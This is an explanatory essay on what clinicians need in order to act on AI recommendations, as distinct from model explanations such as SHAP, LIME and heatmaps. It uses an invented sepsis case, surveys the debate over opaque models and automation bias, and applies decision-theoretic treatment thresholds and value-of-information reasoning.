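# What a clinician needs to know to act on an AI recommendation, and how that differs from explaining the model

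## The recommendation, the model explanation and the basis for action

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a particular patient. Early systems followed rules that experts wrote. Many current ones use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to the records of past patients. Such a model can be accurate even when its users cannot see why it produced a particular output. A model explanation is an account of how the model got from its inputs to its output, and researchers in explainable AI have developed several ways of producing one. The clinician has a different problem, which is deciding whether to follow, change or reject a recommendation for a particular patient. A basis for action is the information needed to make that decision.

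### An invented sepsis case

The following case is invented. A 68-year-old inpatient is on a ward where a model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection so violent that it damages the patient's own organs and can kill. The model puts this patient's risk at 12% and recommends antibiotics. The average risk on the ward is 4%. Next to the recommendation the screen shows four feature scores, in percentage points: lactate +5, breathing rate +4, age +1, platelets −2. (Lactate is an acid that muscles and other tissues release when they burn sugar without enough oxygen; platelets are the blood cells that start clotting.)

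The scores add up to 12 (4 + 5 + 4 + 1 − 2). From them the doctor learns only that two readings account for most of the difference between this patient and the average one, and that the platelet count had a small effect in the opposite direction. The screen does not show that the lactate result is six hours old, how often a 12% alert turns out to be right in patients like this one, or whether to start antibiotics now, draw more blood first, or come back in an hour.

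The doctor also has information the model didn't have: the patient had a convulsive seizure minutes before the nurse drew that blood. Nass, Zur and colleagues (2019), in *Acute metabolic effects of tonic‐clonic seizures*, took blood from epilepsy patients under video monitoring and found that lactate rose 8.7-fold right after a seizure and returned to baseline within two hours. Heavy, deep breathing is common in the same period. The lactate and breathing rate readings together supply nine points. The seizure could account for the lactate, and for the breathing rate as well if the nurse recorded it at the same time.

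A seizure after the blood draw could not explain the six-hour-old lactate result. Lactate from an earlier seizure should be gone by now, so a repeat test is a simple way to check whether the seizure was the cause. If the new sample is still high, something else is raising the lactate, possibly sepsis.

### Four forms of model explanation

The explanation in the invented case takes the form of feature scores, which are most commonly computed with SHAP. The method, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the model's average output, adds the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. The order matters when inputs interact. A high lactate might add six points if it comes first but only four if the fast breathing is already known. SHAP averages over every possible order (24 for four inputs),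 which gives lactate a score of +5 here.

It would be a mistake to subtract those five points because of the seizure and conclude that the risk is 7%. The +5 is the change in predicted risk relative to not knowing the lactate, not relative to a normal lactate, and a normal result might well have pulled the risk below the average. No arithmetic on the scores can account for the seizure either, because the model has no input for it.

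Lundberg and Lee had several audiences in mind when they wrote that interpreting a model correctly helps users trust it appropriately, shows how to improve it, and helps people understand the process it describes. LIME, a method from the year before, fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates it with the example of a doctor using a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The paper's other examples mostly concern people who build models. In one, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

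Feature scores work well in that example because a reader who knows the subject can see at once that "Posting" should not count. The invented sepsis model doesn't have that flaw. It uses lactate and breathing rate, as a doctor would expect, so its scores look sound even when one of those values is misleading.

Heatmaps do a similar job for images by colouring the parts that most influenced the output. The early ones were tools for engineers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell at each position. They also used pictures of the network's inner layers to find and correct faults in an earlier design. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) mapped the image areas that set one class apart from the others. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used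 later method, which computes its map from gradients, a measure of how sensitive the score for one answer is to each region. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues expected the purpose of the map to change as AI improved. While a system is much weaker than people, the map helps researchers find its failures. Once the system is about as good as people, the map should give users appropriate trust, and when it is much better, the map can teach them. If the invented patient had a chest X-ray, a heatmap might colour the base of the right lung. The doctor would know where to look, but not how the model had interpreted the shadow there.

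Similar past cases are a third form. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for physicians who treat sepsis in intensive care. A network finds the 100 past patients whose records most resemble the current one, and the screen can show how many of them had a given outcome, which of the current patient's features are unusual among them, and what their doctors did. For the invented patient, it might show that 12 of the 100 nearest matches had sepsis. This is easier to grasp than a list of scores, but it depends on what the network counts as similar. If the network has no record of seizures, it can't match patients by whether they had one.

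Language model explanations are written reasons that a large language model generates along with its recommendation. They descend from chain-of-thought prompting, a technique used to improve problem solving rather than to inform users. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed models a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. The models then wrote such steps themselves and solved more problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the largest models solved more than twice as many. The gain disappeared when the steps came after the answer. Wei and colleagues suggested that the steps indicate how a model might have reached its answer, but said that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

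Four years later, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) took a much harder line in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* and advised discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. They cite studies in which the written steps did not match the process that produced the answer, and note that users often see only a summary, sometimes one written by a smaller model. Clinicians don't need to go that far. A sentence such as "the lactate is raised" is useful if the doctor can check it against the chart, because the doctor can then rely on the chart, whatever happened inside the model.

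### What a basis for action contains

The idea that explaining how a program works is not enough is older than machine learning. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, and in particular to William Swartout, who in 1983 distinguished explaining what a program did from justifying why that was appropriate. The paper contrasts the questions "How did the AI decide?" and "Why does this make sense?" In its example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of a drug. SHAP values for age, blood pressure and kidney function answer the first question, while the answer to the second is a plain sentence saying that the patient's blood pressure has been good for a month and the kidneys show some decline, so a gentler dose is appropriate. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive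 Information Systems* (2025) records a similar use of "justification" for an explanation of why a decision is a good one, which need not describe the algorithm.

A justification is closer to what the clinician wants, but it is still not a basis for action. In the invented case, a justification might be "This patient has a raised lactate and is breathing fast, which suggests infection, so I recommend antibiotics." This makes sense, but like the feature scores, it leaves out the age of the sample and the seizure. It would also make just as much sense if the model were wrong nine times in ten.

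A basis for action consists of the answers to five questions. The term is close to "basis for the recommendations", which the US Food and Drug Administration uses when discussing software that makes clinical recommendations.

| Question | Answer for the invented patient | Do the feature scores supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system recommend, and against which alternative? | Antibiotics now, against a repeat lactate and a second look within the hour | No |
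| On which data? | A six-hour-old lactate from just after a seizure, plus breathing rate, age and platelets | In part: the inputs, without their times |
| How reliable is it for this kind of patient? | The share of such alerts that proved right in similar inpatients at this hospital | No |
| On what outside evidence? | Studies and guidelines on early antibiotics in sepsis | No |
| What would change it? | A normal fresh lactate, or a falling blood pressure | No |

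The first question should include the alternative because a 12% probability of sepsis justifies antibiotics only if it is above the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating should do more good than harm. The outside evidence also needs to be applied carefully, because early antibiotics are associated with lower mortality in patients who have sepsis, and by the model's estimate this patient has an 88% chance of not having it.

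Real systems differ most from the invented one in their reliability. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used at hundreds of US hospitals, on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. With the alert set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at the University of Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Alerts from the same product, tuned to each site, were therefore right twice as often in Oregon as in Michigan, and a doctor could not learn this from any explanation of a single prediction.

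How often alerts are right also depends on how one counts them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Epic score without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston. When counted once per hospital stay, 14.5% of alerts were right. When counted prediction by prediction, which is closer to how a doctor encounters them, about 4% were right, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Per stay, alerts were right 15.6% of the time in patients aged 34 to 69 and 13.7% of the time in older patients. The Epic score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a score of 12 does not mean a 12% risk.

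Sometimes a model's track record is nearly the whole basis for acting. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, describes a model that predicts a patient will die within 24 hours, too late for treatment to help. The clinician has to call the family, and for that it is enough to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times. The sepsis case is harder because the doctor can still change the outcome and has evidence that the model lacks. Melissa McCradden, an AI ethicist, and Ian Stedman, a lawyer, offer a useful test in the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*. They say physicians should ask what, specifically, the output contributes to the overall clinical picture. For the invented patient it may contribute little, since the doctor can already see the lactate and the breathing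 rate.

People other than the doctor also need such a basis, but for different decisions. The doctor must decide what to do for this patient now. The hospital's compliance officer must decide whether the hospital may use the tool, under what conditions, and whether the records would stand up to an inspection or a lawsuit. The patient, or a relative if the patient is still confused after the seizure, must agree to the antibiotics, ask for something else, or refuse. The spread between Michigan and Oregon is central to the compliance officer's decision but of little use to the patient, who will want to know what happens if they wait an hour.

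### Trust, reliance and decision quality

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of explanations arises because they measure different things, such as trust, reliance and decision quality. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, for lack of time or because switching it on is too much trouble. Decision quality is an outcome, namely whether the patient got the right treatment at the right time.

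Questionnaires capture clinicians' opinions of an AI tool. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions that researchers have asked clinicians, including whether a tool "helps me in making safe clinical decisions" and whether its explanation would help them justify a decision to patients and colleagues. The answers are useful, but they don't measure safety, because a doctor can answer yes to both questions and still prescribe the wrong drug.

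Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same errors. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can score this easily in an experiment because they know each patient's diagnosis. It is harder to judge on the ward, because even if the invented patient turns out not to have sepsis, antibiotics may have been the sensible choice given what the doctor knew at the time. Agreement with the AI is also weak evidence of reliance, since a doctor who would have prescribed antibiotics anyway has not relied on the model.

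Reliance and decision quality need separate measures. Suppose doctors working alone get 70 out of 100 cases right, and the model gets 80. If an explanation persuades the doctors to follow the model every time, their score rises to 80, and researchers running an experiment would measure a benefit. But the doctors have become no better at spotting the model's errors, and they follow all 20 of them. At a hospital where the model gets only 60 right, the same habit would lower their score to 60.

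Calibration has two meanings in this literature. Lee and See use it to mean how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. In statistics, it means how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which is the sense that matters for a risk score. Of the patients given a 12% risk of sepsis, about 12 in 100 should have it. A model can be well calibrated across the whole ward but badly calibrated for patients who have just had a seizure.

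Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated suggestion over other evidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. The doctor would make this error by starting antibiotics because of the old lactate and forgetting the seizure. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

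*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without software. On the invented ward, the equivalent would be a doctor who misses a patient's infection because the score stays low, but would have noticed it without the score.

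## Whether a clinician must know how the model works

The doctor in the sepsis case can order a second lactate test without knowing how the model arrived at 12%. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether clinicians can work that way in general. Some hold that a clinician may act on an opaque model if good studies show that it works. Others think nobody can take responsibility for advice without being able to inspect the reasons behind it.

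### The comparison with drugs

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument against requiring explanations. Doctors may prescribe a drug once trials have shown that it works, even if nobody knows how. London argues that they may also use an opaque model that has passed equally demanding tests, because the same kind of evidence supports it. He adds that explainability can lead to deaths. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes this point before disputing the conclusion. A less accurate model misses some diseases and sends some patients for needless tests. Where little is known about underlying causes, London sees no good reason to prefer such a model because it is easier to explain.

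Nigam Shah told Stanford HAI that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades while researchers were still studying how it relieves pain. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

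The argument is less secure when extended from drugs to models. A trial tests a fixed product in a defined population, and a tablet has the same contents in Oregon as in Michigan. A model's input data vary with the hospital, its laboratory and its patients, and the Epic sepsis alerts were far less reliable in Michigan. Doctors can also use what they know about a drug to treat a patient unlike anyone in the trial. If they know the kidneys clear it, they can lower the dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The hypothetical sepsis model may fail on a patient who has just had a seizure, for a reason a doctor could have seen.

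London's partial answer is to limit each model to the tasks for which researchers have tested its accuracy, as a label limits the uses of a drug, and to repeat the tests on data from several places. This handles differences between hospitals better than explaining any single prediction could. It works less well for unusual patients, since a label can only warn of failures that somebody has foreseen. But a doctor could catch the seizure problem from a list of the model's inputs and the time of the blood draw, without knowing how the model works.

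Buijsman objects to London on different grounds, and argues that even a very accurate model may not improve decisions, because a person decides whether to follow it. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time and could change their minds. They got 53.9% right, against 55.5% for people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one.

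Neither experiment involved clinicians, but both are good reasons to test the doctor and the model together. They don't show that an explanation would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that people who see feature scores mostly perform little better, and suggests that current methods don't give people any real understanding, since those who see the scores are no better at predicting what the model will do next. If so, explanations could still help in principle, but hospitals can't yet get the kind that would. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results than an explainable one, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

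### Explanations as second models

London's argument would hold even if model explanations were perfect. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticized the explanations themselves. They argued, according to Lack and colleagues, that common explanation methods may not provide transparency, build trust or detect bias for individual decisions, and that these methods are no substitute for rigorous validation.

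*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) mentions a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared heatmaps with a human benchmark and found that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. When a heatmap misses the abnormality, a radiologist can't tell from the map whether it misrepresents the model or the model really relied on another part of the image.

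In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued that the near-consensus in favour of explainable AI overstates its benefits and undercounts its drawbacks. They objected that the software finds a readable function whose outputs approximate those of the black box, while the black box "remains the basis for the AI/ML decisions" (quoted in HealthExec). The explanation a clinician reads therefore describes a different model from the one that produced the recommendation.

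Babic, Cohen and Savulescu use LIME to show that a local explanation can be accurate for one case and wrong for others. LIME approximates the black box with a straight line, and if the black box behaves like a curve, the line can touch it at one point but can't follow it everywhere. In their example, a bank's model refuses Steve a loan. The line for Steve gives certain weights to his income and debts, and the line for another applicant, Stacey, would give different ones. In the sepsis case, suppose that each extra unit of lactate adds one point of risk at low levels and five at high levels. A line fitted to a patient with high lactate will show five, which is correct for that patient but would mislead a doctor who took it for a general rule and applied it to patients with low lactate.

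Hatherley and colleagues quote a 2019 objection by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that an explanation is wrong somewhere unless it matches the original model completely. An explanation that did match completely would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points score.

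For some tasks this is clearly possible. Shah's example is a standard calculator for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, which takes nine main inputs, including age, cholesterol and blood pressure, and only multiplies and adds. Doing the same for images and free text is much harder. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer readable models "when feasible" but accept that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. Simpler models need not be less accurate, since several studies that Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

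People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes. Shah describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the model's calculations were more likely to accept its poor estimate than those who saw only the result.

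Hatherley and colleagues reply well to the objection that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model. They point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't record what went on in their brains. They cite one study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, though the studies Buijsman cites found no such improvement. In another study they cite, heatmaps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. Their reply also exposes a gap in Rudin's dilemma. The dilemma proves that an explanation differs from the model somewhere, but a clinician needs to know whether the difference matters for this patient, which can only be settled by measurement.

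### Accountability, consent and error detection

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024), a debate article on intensive care, gives arguments on both sides. The accountability argument is that doctors must answer for their decisions and nobody can answer for advice they don't understand, so doctors need to understand the model. The reply is that doctors already use laboratory tests and MRI scans without fully understanding how they work, and are accountable for choosing to rely on them for a particular patient.

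The argument is stronger after something has gone wrong. Someone then has to find out why the model erred and prevent a repeat, which Buijsman points out is difficult when the model is opaque. But that job falls to the developer and the hospital, who have more time than the doctor on the ward. It also requires an explanation faithful to the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, argue that after-the-fact explanations can't support blame, because they don't reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision.

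*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann and colleagues, 2020) examines the question from technical, legal, medical and patient perspectives, with consent as a central concern. Lack and colleagues cite it for the view that informed consent requires the person to know the steps the system took to reach its output. Abgrall and colleagues worry that opaque systems could bring back paternalism, with the computer in the role of the doctor who knows best.

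This seems to require more than consent normally does. A patient who agrees to antibiotics needs to know the likely benefit, the risks and the alternatives, and can agree to paracetamol without knowing how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu describe a hospital that uses a model to predict when patients will die. The main ethical question is whether a patient should receive such a prediction at all. Explaining how the model calculated it would not address the patient's concern or lessen the prediction's effect on the rest of their life.

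The argument from error detection has the best evidence. Models can learn shortcuts that work in the training data but fail elsewhere, and explanations have exposed some of them. Abgrall and colleagues describe a study by DeGrave and colleagues of models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images. The study used heatmaps and a second network that altered the images, and found that some of the models relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. A radiologist who saw the letter highlighted on a heatmap would have good reason to ignore the model's diagnosis.

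But researchers found those shortcuts by studying the models at length, which is harder for a doctor looking at one patient. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which many participants failed to notice that two explanations of the same output gave priority to opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi concludes that explanations are useful for auditing a model and monitoring it for bias, but that advice that seems transparent can make its users overconfident.

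Even a correct explanation of a real shortcut can be hard to act on. In one model that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, a visit from a priest was among the strong predictors. Abgrall and colleagues consider this a hazard because the predictions would go wrong if visiting habits changed. Shah worries about the opposite mistake, that a doctor might distrust the predictions, which were accurate, because of the priest and not call the family in time. Both are right. The doctor can't tell from the explanation which danger is present, but could tell from a recent check of the model's accuracy on that ward.

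### Feature scores and causes

Shah thinks people talk past each other because they want explanations for three different purposes. Engineers want to know how the model computes its output so that they can debug it. Clinicians often want a causal explanation of why these findings go with this outcome in the body. Anyone who has to rely on the model wants whatever information would justify trusting it, which may be just its track record. For the heart risk calculator, one explanation serves all three purposes, because the arithmetic is simple, cholesterol and blood pressure do contribute to heart disease, and a high score points to a treatment. For most complex models the three explanations differ, and showing people the wrong kind can make them distrust an accurate model, as with the priest.

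The most serious confusion is between an engineering explanation and a causal one. In arguing for explainable models, Abgrall and colleagues say that a warning that identifies the factors behind a prediction lets doctors concentrate on those they can change. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show why this is unsafe. A feature score describes how the model uses a variable, which doesn't establish that changing the variable in the patient would change the outcome.

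They demonstrated this with simulated patients, so they could decide in advance what caused what. Smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Diabetes caused kidney disease and led to insulin prescriptions, but insulin had no effect on the kidneys. Age raised the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease made a hospital stay more likely. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, giving it smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. In a test on 100,000 more, it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that if you paired a random patient who had kidney disease with one who didn't, the model would give the first a higher risk 80% of the time.

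The SHAP scores for this sound model would make terrible medical advice:

| Variable | Its true role in the simulation | What the SHAP scores showed | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | No effect on the kidneys | The strongest predictor, raising the risk | It stood in for diabetes, which the model lacked |
| Age | Raises the risk | Greater age lowered the prediction | Younger people in hospital were more likely to be there because of kidney disease |
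| Smoking | Raises the risk, through blood pressure | The weakest predictor | Blood pressure already carried the same information |

A doctor who used the scores to guide treatment would stop the insulin, which would not protect anyone's kidneys and would probably make diabetic patients sicker. Rejecting the model because the effect of age is the opposite of what doctors expect would not help either. That pattern was real among hospital patients, and the model predicted well because it had learned it. An implausible explanation is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

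Carriero and colleagues stress that the problem applies as much to the readable models that Rudin recommends as to SHAP, because those models also learn associations from data. Researchers can design a model to estimate the effect of one treatment, but the assumptions this requires usually hold for at most one variable, so the scores for the other variables still can't be read as causal effects. Even the heart risk calculator uses whether the patient takes blood pressure tablets as an input, and nobody should stop the tablets to improve the score. Doctors know from trials of cholesterol drugs that lowering cholesterol helps.

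The objection has limits, because diagnostic evidence doesn't have to be a cause of the disease. A raised lactate is useful evidence of sepsis because sepsis causes it. The doctor in the invented case can use the feature scores to see which readings to double-check, but not to decide what to treat. A drug that only lowered the patient's lactate would lower the model's estimate without treating the infection.

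### Judging the decision instead of the model

Melissa McCradden and Ian Stedman propose changing what clinicians have to justify. According to the University of Adelaide's account of their paper in the *Future Healthcare Journal*, a good clinical decision advances the goals of care and is legally defensible. Whether a decision does both depends on all the evidence and resources the clinician had, and on the patient's situation and wishes. The AI output is only part of that evidence, and a clinician can make an ethical decision without understanding how the model produced it. Lack and colleagues, including McCradden, connect this to the reasonable physician standard, under which a doctor must use tools and evidence as a competent physician would. Ideally, that includes knowing which kinds of cases the tool is more likely to get wrong, which researchers can establish by measuring its performance.

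The sepsis case fits this standard well. A doctor can reasonably order a fresh lactate because of the seizure, or start antibiotics because the blood pressure is falling, without needing to mention the model.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu reach a similar position by separating the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that show the act was right. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to discover what went on in that judge's mind. They think people should treat AI decisions the same way. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limits in both positions and propose "institutional explanations", which Hatherley and colleagues describe as information about who designed a system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users.

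A good reason for a decision may not be the actual one. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who refuses to pay for new equipment, citing the budget, but is really worried about losing influence. The budget may be a good reason, but it won't help anyone predict what the manager will do when money becomes available. Likewise, a doctor can't tell from a sound medical case for antibiotics how the model would respond to a normal lactate. For that, the doctor would need a faithful model explanation or a chance to enter the new value and see the result.

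Judging the decision also works less well when the clinician has only the AI's recommendation to go on. Buijsman quotes two defenders of opaque AI, Durán and Jongsma, who hold that doctors may trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable. But if a doctor can't work out the dose independently, "I considered all the evidence" means little more than "I followed the system". If most doctors do the same, following the system becomes the standard for a competent physician, whether or not it is safe. Buijsman therefore recommends avoiding systems that practically make the final decision and that a human merely checks, and using opaque AI in supporting roles that leave clinicians able to explain the decision themselves. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), reviewing arguments from both sides, similarly find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not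 against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

Both sides want evidence that the system works where clinicians will use it, and neither thinks a persuasive explanation can replace that evidence. Both also expect the clinician to have good reasons for the final decision. Their remaining disagreement is largely about a factual question, whether clinicians who see a model explanation become better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice than clinicians who see only the recommendation. The researchers who develop explanation methods have seldom tested this. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method while only 11% included a study with users.

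## When extra information improves a decision

In decision theory, information improves a decision only if it might change what the doctor does, which limits how a model explanation could help. For the invented sepsis patient, whether an explanation could change the doctor's decision depends on the treatment threshold.

### Deriving the treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient has sepsis, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. The expected benefit of antibiotics is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the first is larger:

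p × B > (1 − p) × H, or, rearranged, p > H / (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version of the model, by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: treated with the disease, untreated with the disease, treated without it, and untreated without it. B is how much treatment raises utility for a patient with the disease, and H is how much it lowers utility for a patient without the disease. Only these two differences affect the choice, so nobody has to put a value on being well or ill as such.

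Suppose a needless course of antibiotics does one unit of harm (H = 1) and treating real sepsis does nine units of good (B = 9). The treatment threshold is then 1/10, or 10%. At a 12% probability of sepsis, the doctor should treat, but the expected gain is only 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = 0.20 units.

Suppose the hospital reviewed its past alerts and found that only 5% of alerts like this one turned out to be sepsis when the patient had just had a seizure. The expected result of treating is then 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.50, so a doctor who must decide now should withhold antibiotics.

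The feature scores could not have reversed the decision. The model would give a second patient with the same four readings but no seizure the same 12% and the same scores (+5, +4, +1, −2), so a doctor relying on the scores would have to treat both patients alike, although only one of them should get antibiotics. A high lactate just after a seizure is weak evidence of sepsis, because the seizure itself usually raises lactate. Lactate rose above 2.5 mmol/L, a cutoff from earlier research, in about 95% of the seizures that Nass and colleagues recorded. Even if every septic patient were above that level too, a high lactate just after a seizure would raise the odds of sepsis by only about 6% (1 ÷ 0.947). The patients in that study had epilepsy and were 33 years old on average, so the exact figure may not hold for a 68-year-old on a ward.

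A doctor can often test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. Suppose, generously, that a repeat lactate catches 80% of sepsis cases, gives a false alarm in 10% of other patients, and waiting for the result does no harm. Testing is the best choice when the probability of sepsis is between about 1% and 33%, which covers both the 12% and the 5% estimates. If waiting an hour harms septic patients, the range shrinks.

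In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether doctors decide this way. They gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, written cases about a blood clot in the lung and about leukaemia. In the clot cases, they held the probability of a clot at 50% and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Fewer respondents chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the formula predicts. But a model that combined the formula with the regret doctors expected to feel predicted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the first version of each case included the correct threshold. A doctor can have the right probability and still depart from the threshold, for instance out of fear of missing a case.

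### The value of a signal

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the same kind of reasoning to work out what an explanation could be worth. They start by specifying the actions the doctor can take (antibiotics or none) and the possible states (sepsis or no sepsis). The doctor doesn't know which state is true. A utility function scores each pair of action and state. On the invented ward, treating a septic patient scores 9, treating anyone else scores −1, and not treating scores 0. The last component is the signals, which are whatever the doctor can see before acting, such as the patient's data, the model's prediction and the explanation.

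Next they imagine an ideal agent who knows exactly how often each combination of signals occurs with each state. On seeing a signal, this agent updates the probability of sepsis by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's average score over all patients is

R(V) = average over signals v of [the best expected utility any action can achieve, given v]

Without signals, the agent knows only the base rates and has to pick one action for everybody. The best average score it can get this way is R(∅). R(V) is the best average score anyone can get using the signals V. The value of the information is the difference, Δ = R(V) − R(∅).

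Suppose 100 patients have the same four readings as the invented patient, so all of them get a 12% alert, and 12 of them are septic. Twenty of the 100 have just had a seizure, and one of those 20 is septic, compared with 11 of the other 80.

| What the ideal agent knows | Best policy | Total score for 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Only that 12 in 100 have sepsis | Treat everyone | 12 × 9 − 88 = 20 |
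| The feature scores as well | Treat everyone | 20 |
| Who has just had a seizure | Treat the 80 who have not | 11 × 9 − 69 = 30 |

Knowing about the seizures is worth 10 units, or 0.1 per patient, even though it means leaving one septic patient untreated for now. The feature scores are worth nothing here, because they are the same for all 100 patients.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

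The result holds well beyond patients with identical readings. Let X be the patient's data, including the model's inputs, Ŷ the prediction, and Z an explanation computed from the two. Proposition 1 of Guo, Ustun and Hullman is that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

An ideal agent who already has the data and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If you can produce one signal from another without learning anything more about the patient, the new signal can't be worth more than the original. Anyone with the inputs, the prediction and the explanation method could compute the explanation's feature scores, so the scores can't improve the ideal agent's decisions. The scores can't make those decisions worse either, because the agent can ignore them.

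The paper states a corollary of the same argument: an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction either. Prediction models can still help hospitals, because real doctors don't know how often each combination of lactate, breathing rate, age and platelets goes with sepsis, and a good model supplies much of that information. Proposition 1 therefore leaves open whether explanations help doctors, but it rules out that they do so by providing evidence about the patient beyond what was in the data.

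An explanation has to help by making up for something the reader lacks. The simplest case is a doctor who hasn't seen the inputs. Someone covering 30 patients at night may not have opened this patient's results, and could learn something new from a line reading "lactate +5", although a plain list of recent results would work just as well. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two other kinds of reader who might benefit. One gets only an imprecise version of the data and would find it easier to learn what the explanation's scores mean for the patient than to combine the raw readings. The other knows the probabilities but chooses badly, perhaps from lack of time, and could use the explanation to judge whether the prediction is likely to be right.

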